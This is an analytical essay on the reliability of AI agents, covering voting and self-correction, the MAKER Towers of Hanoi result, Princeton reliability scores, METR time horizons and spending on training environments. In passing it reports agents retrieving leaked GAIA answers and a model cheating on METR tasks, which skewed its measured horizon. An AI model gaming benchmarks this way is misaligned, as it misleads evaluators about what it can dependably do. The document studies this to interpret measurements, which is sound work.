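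No method that picks one of the models' answers can get a question right if every model gets it wrong, so these questions set a floor on the error rate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330, or 5.2%. The true floor may well be lower than 5%, because a faulty answer key would look exactly like a shared error. Chen also had to regrade the results after an earlier automatic grader misread some models' answers.

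In the same study, Chen took 79 graduate-level science questions on which at least one model had always been right when the questions were multiple choice. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10. With only a few options, some model in a large group is likely to choose the right one, if only by luck. Office tasks rarely come with a short list of possible answers, so votes on multiple-choice tests probably overstate what a group of models can do at work.

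### Models that correct themselves

A model could also review its own answer, which costs little and needs no other system. But each review can spoil a right answer as well as repair a wrong one. If a is the model's accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that it repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often 29 openly available models corrected wrong answers, and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones, when they reconsidered without new information. Reconsidering lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on a test of cause and effect. One version of Llama 3.1 initially got 89% of the reading questions right. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to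 wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

Self-correction gets harder as a model becomes more reliable. If a model is 99% accurate and repairs 35% of its errors, self-correction raises its accuracy only if it spoils fewer than about one in 280 right answers. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three older models was right 94% of the time but repaired only 16.7% of its errors, while the other two repaired 27% and 29%.

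Better methods can help models correct their errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models reason in separate steps, so that they could retry from the step where they went wrong. This raised accuracy by 20% to 40% when the models had a perfect checker for their answers, and it still helped when they had to judge the answers themselves.

Working agents can also get new evidence of their errors, which Zhang deliberately withheld. A coding agent, for example, can run its program and see it crash. Self-correction is therefore probably more effective in programming than these experiments suggest. In work such as legal analysis, where the agent may have only its own opinion to go on, its effectiveness is probably closer to what the experiments found.

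### A million steps without an error

In late 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues) showed how well error correction can work when errors are independent. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models that worked through the whole puzzle alone usually failed with more than five or six disks, or about 60 moves.

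MAKER made a separate request to a model for every move. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passed to the next request. MAKER threw away any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were more often wrong. It repeated each request until one answer had three more votes than any other.

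If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, then a lead of k votes gives

P(correct move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Taking its first answer every time would produce about 1,000 errors in a million-move puzzle. Each additional vote by which the winning answer must lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so with a required lead of three votes, the chance of any error in the puzzle is about 0.1%. A puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of four votes for about the same chance of an error.

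The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and the model wasn't retrained. Beforehand, the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice. No move went wrong both times, so errors were close to independent. But a few moves were much harder for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move was small and similar to the rest, and an ordinary computer program can solve it perfectly. They chose the puzzle to study whether models can carry out a known plan. They say it is an open question which important problems people or models can divide into such small steps. The method also requires the right answer to be at least as likely as any wrong one at every step.

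That last condition fails in a slightly different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the strategy and used the same kind of step-by-step voting. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 pieces on each side, 16% of the time with 12, and never with 13, although that version takes only 195 moves. The model got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time, and on those moves, adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

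Pushkin and Abbé's system could still get past the hard moves. When votes disagreed, it asked the model to plan eight moves ahead, which often exposed a bad move, and combined plans from neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. They also found that different models got stuck on different moves, so mixing models might help more here than it did on the exam-style questions.

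Ordinary work is less regular than either puzzle. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes how one wrong classification in a tax calculation can distort later decisions about the country, the rate and any exemptions. Voting on each later step doesn't help when every voter starts from the same error. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies the theory of error-correcting codes to groups of agents and treats MAKER as an example of how cross-checking can push errors close to zero. But its basic theory doesn't cover models that debate one another, because such models can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

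### Which thresholds tolerate failure

How much reliability a threshold requires depends mainly on what a failed attempt costs and how easily someone can recognise a success.

An AI agent can fail often in formal mathematics and still be useful. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so failed attempts use up little except computing time. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 95% chance of proving it within 300. Other parts of the work are harder to check. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) reports that an agent could prove clearly stated pieces of a result in mathematical physics, but a person had to decide where to divide the problem and when to give up on an approach. It also warns that AI systems are quickly getting better at making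 these decisions.

Good tests can catch errors in software, as a proof checker does, but they miss some bugs that a proof checker would catch. A company can cheaply retry until a program passes, but how reliable the shipped program is depends on the tests.

Some AI research tolerates errors much better than other AI research. An agent can run hundreds of small experiments, discard the ones that crash and measure whether a new method beats the old one. But a failed training run for a large model may waste millions of dollars, and a wrong conclusion can mislead everyone who builds on it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI for research in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would go unnoticed if the models that proposed and checked it shared a blind spot. This risk would be especially high in a laboratory staffed by copies of one model. Automating AI research may therefore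 require only modest reliability in running experiments but much higher reliability in interpreting the results.

With some dangerous abilities, a single success is enough to cause harm. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a computer network, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which the institute counted as a first. A 30% success rate is too low for processing a company's invoices, but it might be enough for an attacker who can try ten times. Failed attempts still carry some risk for the attacker, because a real network's owners may notice them and respond. The rate is also uncertain. With only 10 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

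Unsupervised work with irreversible actions needs the most reliability. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 irreversible payments a day. At 99.9% reliability it makes about one wrong payment a day, and at 99.999% it makes one every 100 days. Retrying can't recover the money, so any correction has to happen before the payment. Shared errors also matter more here, because a thousand copies of one model may all misread the same new form on the same morning, which a thousand clerks are unlikely to do.

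Companies can lower these requirements by making actions reversible. If the bank holds each payment for a day, another system or a person has time to stop it, and a less reliable agent may be good enough. But the actions that can't wait or can't be undone still determine how reliable an AI must be to do a whole job alone.

### What a failed safety test can show

Safety evaluators usually want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, and a low success rate can mislead them. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is 1%, ten attempts will probably all fail, but someone who can make 500 independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

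Better tools can raise the success rate just as quickly. Pushkin and Abbé raised o4-mini's success rate on the same puzzle from zero to 76% without changing the model. Anyone who had tested the model only with step-by-step voting would have concluded that it could not solve the puzzle. Low reliability is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous threshold is far away, particularly when success is easy to recognise and failed attempts are easy to repeat.

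Evaluators can learn more from how the attempts fail. If a model gets stuck in a different place each time, retries or a checker will probably help. If it always fails at the same step, more retries may not help, but a better tool or a different model might. Evaluators could test how much depends on that step by giving the model the answer and seeing whether it can complete the rest of the task.

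## What measurements of AI reliability show so far

A Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, which measures accuracy and reliability separately, found that AI agents became much more accurate between early 2024 and mid-2026 but only slightly more reliable. Over part of the same period, METR found that the length of tasks agents could complete 80% of the time grew more than tenfold. The first result could support a forecast of years of delay and the second a forecast of reliability soon, but they conflict less than they seem to, because the Princeton scores leave out much of the improvement that METR measures.

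### How the Princeton study works

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

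The researchers have each agent attempt every task five times. They then repeat the tests with the instructions reworded, with the data format changed, and with a 20% chance of faults such as a tool failing to respond. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers turn all this into twelve scores between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What the scores measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
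| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy survives tool faults, changes of format, and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate on average (calibration), whether successes get higher confidence than failures (discrimination), and a Brier score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. That score is one minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

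In the final results on the study's website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy across the two benchmarks ranges from 17% for the weakest agent to 80% for the strongest. Those two agents have reliability scores of 0.69 and 0.85. The final version added models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. Reliability rose a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessors.

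The same model's reliability can also differ between the two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scores 0.89 for reliability on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, according to the tracker's page *Agent: GPT-5.5*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's booking system leaves an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does. If so, reliability measured in a controlled setting may not carry over to less structured work.

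Most agents handled tool faults and format changes well. Rewording the instructions hurt some of them much more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a completely different search. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to do a task. Models that reason before acting were generally more reliable, but their accuracy improved faster than their reliability.

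Recent models' confidence is closer to their real success rate on average. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which results to check. On GAIA, agents have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest are worse. On τ-bench, recent models are generally better at this, but for most agents, handing the least confident runs to a person would still have been little better than choosing runs at random.

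This ability could save a lot of labour. Suppose a company's agent processes 1,000 documents and gets 50 wrong. If all 50 were among the 100 it was least confident about, people would have to check only those 100. The company could then remove most of the checking long before the agent reached 99.9% accuracy.

### What the final version corrected

The preprint's formula for consistency overstated how much results varied from run to run, so any task with mixed results scored zero. An agent that succeeded on four of five attempts got the same score as one that succeeded on half. Four successes in five attempts score 0.36 under the corrected formula.

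The error made agents look less consistent than they were. In their blog post about the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. In the final table, it ranges from 55% to 87%, although some of the rise may come from the newer models. Four readers had noticed the error independently.

The researchers also found three ways for agents to get GAIA's answers. Agents could access a file that contained them, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases, agents had gone straight to one of those copies. The researchers closed these leaks and fixed other faults, including one that made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. They still found that accuracy was rising much faster than reliability.

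### Why flat scores can hide fewer failures

Rabanser and colleagues separated reliability from accuracy because two equally accurate agents can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails the same tasks, a company can give those tasks to someone else, but if it fails at random, the company has to check everything. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are too far from perfect for this to matter.

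However, this separation makes their scores a poor guide to how often agents fail. The consistency score for a task, (2p − 1)², is 0.36 whether the agent succeeds on 20% or 80% of attempts. The least accurate agent on GAIA is right 12.9% of the time and the most accurate 79.2%, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, according to the tracker's page *Benchmark: GAIA*.

On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku, released in early 2024, succeeded on 20.5% of runs, while GPT-5.5 failed on that same share and succeeded on 79.5%. The table compares these two models and GPT-5.2, using the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The counts are worked out from the published scores, which fit three runs of each task, not the five that the paper describes. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs (three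 per task), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that figure.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of 78 | 16 | 47 | 62 |
| Tasks with mixed results, out of 26 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Chance that a success is repeated on another run | 56% | 87% | 92% |

The last row is the closest to reliability in the sense of doing dependably what the system is able to do. With three runs per task, it equals

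(S − M) / S,

where S is the number of successful runs and M is the number of tasks with mixed results. When Claude 3 Haiku had succeeded at a task, it failed on another run 44% of the time. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 8%. That is more than a fivefold improvement, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.07.

A fivefold improvement in roughly two years is about three-quarters of a nine. At that pace, getting from 92% to 99% would take another two and a half years. This estimate is very rough because it depends on few tasks. For instance, the whole difference in outcome consistency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 comes from a single task. The comparison may also overstate GPT-5.5's advantage, because the study tested another version of GPT-5.2 with a medium reasoning setting.

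The other parts of the overall score also have problems. Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench, so newer models had almost no room to improve. The predictability score can rise with accuracy alone. If an agent reports 95% confidence on every task, its score rises from 0.28 to 0.82 as its success rate rises from 20% to 80%, even though its reported confidence still doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail. Some of the small rise in measured reliability may therefore just be a rise in accuracy.

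Consistency scores will become more informative as agents improve. An agent that averages 95% on a benchmark must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, and at 99% the minimum rises to 0.96. So if agents do gain another nine or two of reliability, the Princeton measure will show it. The ambiguity mainly affects the range of average scores that agents have just passed through.

The results also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. The researchers used one such program for each benchmark; for GAIA, it was the general-purpose HAL Generalist Agent. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% with HAL Generalist Agent and 42% with another program, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, a page on the same Princeton website. With Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, it scored 78%, and 95.5% after people corrected the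 grading by hand.

Better software might raise reliability on GAIA just as sharply, though nobody has shown that it would. The researchers plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. They may have made agents look too reliable by turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's answers where the model allowed it. Developers sometimes need that randomness for the best accuracy.

### The record at 80% success

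METR measures how often agents succeed, so its results directly reflect any fall in failures. Its T80 figure rose from about an hour and a half in April 2026 to 3 hours 6 minutes in May, with Claude Mythos Preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a T50 of about an hour, which implies a T80 of 10 to 15 minutes by the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons.

A longer horizon also means fewer failures on short tasks. On those figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have failed at least 20% of 15-minute tasks. The logistic and Weibull curves fitted earlier to Mythos Preview's results imply that it would fail 3% or 4%. These estimates suggest that agents gained about as much reliability in 14 months on METR's software tasks as they did in two years on τ-bench.

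The UK's AI Security Institute also tracks an 80% horizon, for cyber tasks, and reported results above the earlier trend in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). These results are useful support from a second organisation, although success on cyber tasks, as on METR's tasks, is fairly easy to check. Both sets of results provide little evidence about work such as advising a client, where people may disagree about whether the agent succeeded.

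We shouldn't read much into the doubling of T80 between April and May, because it came from adding one model, and METR has few long tasks on which to test it. METR's changes to its tasks may also explain part of any difference between old and new results. Even on tasks as long as its T80, an agent still fails one time in five, which is less than one nine (90%) of reliability.

Cheating by models has made the newest measurements even harder to interpret. METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June 2026, ranges from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on whether runs in which the model cheated count as failures or successes. The difference is about 4.6 doublings, or at least a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

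Someone who wants dependable work would count a run in which the agent cheats as a failure, so the 11-hour figure is the better guide to reliability. It may understate capability, though, since the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. The Princeton team had a similar problem when agents looked up GAIA's answers. In both cases, researchers had to find the cheating before they could interpret the scores, and they may well have missed some.

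### Results from real research

Agents look much less reliable in OpenAI's own research work than in METR's tests. Naam read the company's charts as showing that in early 2026 its agents could do tasks of only about 15 minutes with 80% success, and that this length was barely growing. METR's estimate of the 80%-success task length (T80) for Mythos Preview is about 12 times as long.

OpenAI's October success rates were 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those rates, using the geometric midpoint of each time range, gives a rough T50 of about 2.2 hours and a T80 of about 16 minutes. That is close to Naam's figure for early 2026, which suggests little progress since then.

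Two success rates can't determine a curve very precisely, however. If the agents had succeeded at 38% of the longer tasks, the same calculation would give a T80 of about 7 minutes, and at 32% it would give 28 minutes. A higher success rate gives a shorter T80 here because it makes the curve flatter, so the curve has to be extended further down to short tasks before it reaches 80%. The T50 is much more stable, between 2 and 2.4 hours in all three cases, and is also far below METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

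The gap has several possible causes besides unreliability. OpenAI used different models from the one METR tested. METR's scale is based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes might take a newcomer much longer because the researcher already knows the code. Real research tasks may also come with vaguer instructions, and more consistent execution wouldn't fix failures caused by missing information.

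OpenAI's success rates also include tasks that agents completed with human help, which made up more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks between January and July. If that proportion still held in October, agents completed fewer than 18 in 100 four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. METR's agents get no such help, so comparing the two sets of success rates makes OpenAI's agents look better than they should.

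Some interventions take much more human time than others, though. A researcher who spends five minutes pointing out a wrong file and then leaves the agent to finish has still saved most of a day, while one who has to rethink the whole approach has saved much less. The share of tasks that needed help therefore shows that agents can't yet work alone for that long, but it doesn't measure how much human labour remains.

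In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no fixed answer. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

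Two rejections are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%, by the same calculation that gives 26% for ten failures in a row. Still, the way these projects failed looks more like missing judgment than unreliability. The agents could write and run the code, so they had much of the dependable execution that AI still lacks on the last-obstacle view, but they didn't produce research that experts would accept. A different model also fell short on the same question, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. However, the original authors may have judged the agents' work partly by how closely it resembled their own.

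More recent models still fail most long professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* includes 122 such tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%, a difference of four tasks. The leaderboard also lists a score that apparently includes partial credit, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 77.4%. If every task it passed scored 100%, the ones it failed averaged about 58%. A typical failure would then include a good deal of correct work, but the published results don't show whether the agent would pass those tasks on another attempt.

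### Which results each reading predicted

The slow rise in the Princeton scores is weak evidence that unreliability will delay advanced AI for years, even though that view predicted it. The formula could give similar consistency scores to an agent with 20% accuracy and one with 80% accuracy, although the second fails far less often. The scores might therefore have risen about as slowly so far even if agents were rapidly becoming reliable.

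The results on confidence are better evidence for delay. On GAIA's open-ended tasks, agents have become more accurate but not noticeably better at discrimination, the ability to flag their own failures. Discrimination has no built-in tendency to stay flat as accuracy rises, so this result is evidence against the different parts of reliability arriving together. Calibration did improve, however, so developers can clearly make progress on at least part of the problem.

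METR's T80 results fit better with reliability arriving early than with delay. If agents had been gaining abilities without becoming more dependable, T50 should have grown faster than T80. In the original data the two doubled at about the same pace, although both came from the same fitted curve. People who expect delay can reply that they never claimed the first nine would come slowly. Dolgov's warning, for example, is about how much more effort each later nine takes, and no one has yet measured agents on enough long tasks to test that.

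The difference between METR's tests and OpenAI's work weakens the case that the jump will begin in AI research. OpenAI's developers have the newest models, strong reasons to use them and no need to persuade a customer, yet Naam found almost no growth at 80% success. A gap like this is expected if unreliability will delay advanced AI for years, and Karpathy distrusts impressive demonstrations for much the same reason. But if the agents mainly lacked context or judgment, the gap counts against both the prediction of a long delay and the prediction of a rapid jump, since both assume that unreliability is the main obstacle.

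The projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied are the most direct evidence against the claim that reliability is the last obstacle, because the agents managed the engineering but experts still rejected the results. The projects also give little support to the claim that unreliability will delay advanced AI for years. If poor judgment keeps AI from doing research alone, the delay may be long, but unreliability won't be the cause.

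The human interventions at OpenAI fit both readings. An agent that needs help only once in an eight-hour task may be close to working alone, and removing that last intervention would then free much labour. But the remaining interventions may be the hardest to remove, as they have been for self-driving cars. Partly correct work on Snorkel AI's tasks is equally ambiguous, because an agent can be one small fix away from passing or can lack the skill the task was testing.

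## What heavy investment in a known problem tells a forecaster

AI developers can see these failures at least as well as outsiders can, and they are spending large sums to fix them. Some people conclude that agents will soon be reliable, because some of the richest companies in the world are working on the problem and whoever solves it will make a fortune. Others conclude that they won't be. Those same companies have already spent billions and their agents still fail, so the problem must be very hard.

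Both arguments rest on the fact that developers have spent heavily on reliability and haven't achieved it. Whether this should make a forecaster more or less optimistic depends on whether this result would be more likely if the problem were tractable or if it weren't.

### Weighing the spending against the lack of success

Investors will pay for a small chance at a large prize. If making agents reliable were worth $1 trillion to a company, a 5% chance of success would justify spending up to $50 billion. The prize could be much larger, since, as Patel points out, knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Heavy spending therefore shows that investors don't think the problem is hopeless. But they would probably spend nearly as much on a hard problem as on an easy one, as they did with self-driving cars.

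Heavy spending on reliability is only weak evidence that the problem will be solved soon. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a forecaster starts at even odds between reliability being tractable, so that a well-funded effort solves it within a few years, and its being hard, so that it takes much longer. The forecaster thinks companies would spend this heavily with probability 0.9 if the problem were tractable and 0.8 if it were hard. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, meaning the spending is only slightly more probable in the tractable case. By Bayes' rule, learning about the spending raises the chance of an early solution from 50% to 53%.

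The forecaster also thinks that after this much spending, a tractable problem would remain unsolved with probability 0.3 and a hard one with probability 0.9. Taking both observations together,

P(soon solved) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.99 ≈ 27%.

Almost all of the change comes from the lack of success, and so depends on the 0.3, which is hard to estimate. If most of the money arrived only in the last year or two, even a tractable problem might well be unsolved. Raising the 0.3 to 0.6 makes the answer 43%, and raising it to 0.8 makes the answer 50%, because the spending and the lack of success then cancel exactly.

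Calling a problem "unsolved" also ignores partial progress. Agents fail METR's tasks much less often than they did in early 2025. We would expect that kind of improvement more often with a tractable problem than with a hard one.

Forecasters can easily count the lack of success twice. If someone looks at today's unreliable agents and gives even odds of an early solution, that estimate already reflects the fact that the problem is unsolved, so they shouldn't cut it to 27% for that reason.

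### How much of the money goes to reliability

Most AI spending is not aimed specifically at reliability. The largest cloud companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital projects, according to Fortune (2026). They use the data centres to serve customers and train models of every kind, so the total is a poor measure of how hard anyone is working on reliability.

Spending on practice environments is a better measure. An environment might be a copy of a website, a spreadsheet program or a code repository, with tasks for the model to attempt and a verifier that scores each attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

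Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI was on course to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The two companies differ in size, but the comparison suggests that environments are a small part of what developers spend.

Companies that sell training material have grown quickly. Mercor, which hires professionals to write tasks and grade answers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that about 91% of that money came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. American firms also sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers,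 according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

In November Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its founder, Brendan Foody, argued that "every job in the economy" will need its own reliable agent, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Mercor sells training for such agents, so he would profit if he were right. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"* (2026). Most of that revenue therefore pays for hours of expert work rather than research into new methods.

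We can't add up these figures to get total spending on reliability, because the same environment can teach a model a new skill or make it more dependable at an old one. Developers seem to focus mostly on new skills. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time. One said that a developer might drop a task once the model passes about 70% of attempts, well short of one nine (90%).

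Developers have a technical reason to move on from tasks a model almost always completes. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce whatever worked, so the model learns nothing when every attempt succeeds. If a developer runs batches of 64 attempts per task, practically every batch includes some failures at a 70% success rate. At 99%, about 53% of batches have no failures, and at 99.9%, about 94% have none.

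Each further nine of reliability makes failures ten times rarer, so developers need about ten times as many attempts to see the same number of them. This increase fits Dolgov's estimate for self-driving cars. Developers could avoid running that many attempts themselves by collecting failures from customers, or by finding a method that learns more from each failure.

Buyers have also become more demanding. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that model developers now calculate the return on the data they buy, test what happens without it, and blacklist suppliers of messy data. Continued buying after such checks would be better evidence that environments work than the first purchases were. But the checks may measure only whether a model gets better at new tasks, not whether it stops failing at old ones.

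Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that better training environments are unlikely to cause a jump in AI performance, though some people expect one because they think poor environments have been holding training back. Developers have presumably been buying better environments all along, and the resulting gains are part of the trend that METR measures. A forecaster who extends that trend has therefore already assumed that investment will keep producing gains, and shouldn't count heavy spending again as a reason to predict earlier dates.

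### What the purchases suggest about learning

In December 2025 Patel took the spending on environments as a sign that human-level AI isn't close. Models wouldn't need the environments if they would soon be able to learn on the job, he argued, and they couldn't do most jobs without that ability. He thinks the choice of skills is especially revealing, because a company about to automate its own researchers wouldn't need to teach its models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides.

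Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. He thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and its staff do many other small tasks that need judgment. Building a separate training programme for each task would cost more than it saved.

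Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, compares the purchases to the expert systems of an earlier era, for which specialists wrote their reasoning as computer code. Today specialists supply thousands of worked examples instead. This led Millidge to move his own forecast only "slightly" later.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that teaching a skill once during training may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He agrees about browsers and other common tools, but thinks that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. The second is that developers need these methods only until they build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn from experience. He finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for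 most of a century.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different answer in February 2026. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned from a narrow set of literary texts and did poorly on anything else. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a pattern in house prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course when developers add more kinds of task.

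If Amodei is right, developers will get general ability by buying environments for thousands of skills, and the purchases are not a sign that they have given up on it. He says training on tasks with checkable answers already improves models at tasks without checkable answers. Chetan Rane of Scale AI was more cautious. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said there was proof of some generalisation but that "there are fundamental limitations". Both men have a commercial interest in the answer. Amodei wants investors to expect general ability, and Rane's company sells more environments if every skill needs its own.

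Developers may also be buying environments to win customers. Even a company that expected models to learn on the job within three years would want customers before then, and customers want help with slides and spreadsheets now. So developers would probably buy environments whether or not they thought general learning was near. It would be more useful to test whether models trained in more environments pick up an unfamiliar task faster without further training than to count purchases.

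Even if Patel is right, his argument doesn't show that reliability will come late. Developers might make models dependable at thousands of skills without enabling them to learn new ones on the job. His argument counts mainly against the claim that reliability is the only thing missing.

A company's total spending is an even poorer guide to what its leaders believe. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing power if he thought an AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" might be only a year or two away. Amodei replied that companies have to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and that if Anthropic bought enough computing power to support $1 trillion in annual revenue but earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He was much less sure how quickly customers would pay for the technology than how quickly it would improve. Leaders who expect very rapid progress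 may therefore still spend cautiously. Amodei also suspects that some competitors with bigger budgets don't understand the risks they are taking.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Forecasters can also ask how much more effort a problem of unknown difficulty is likely to need. Cotton-Barratt (2014) presented simple models for this in an Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*, and in an essay for the university's Future of Humanity Institute. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture and producing a machine superintelligence.

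Cotton-Barratt supposes that each problem takes a fixed amount of total effort to solve. For many research problems, we don't know that amount even to within a factor of ten. He therefore suggests a log-uniform prior, a starting belief that gives equal probability to each doubling of the effort a problem might need.

Let x be the effort that people have already made without success, and b the most that the problem could need. The chance that they solve it as total effort grows from x to y is

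P(solved) = ln(y / x) / ln(b / x).

The difficulty must lie between x and b. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between them is ln(b / x), and raising total effort from x to y covers ln(y / x) of it. If b is 1,000 times x, doubling the total effort gives a 10% chance of success, and doubling it five times, to 32 times the original, gives 50%.

New spending matters only in relation to what people have already spent. With the same thousandfold range, an extra $1 billion gives a 35% chance of success if they have spent $100 million so far, but only 1.4% if they have spent $10 billion. When annual spending stops growing, each doubling of the total takes longer than the last. A company that spends the same amount every year doubles its total in the second, fourth and eighth years.

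The answer also depends on the upper bound, which is a guess.

| Most effort the problem could need | Chance of success from one doubling | Chance of success from five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the effort so far | 15% | 75% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | 5% | 25% |

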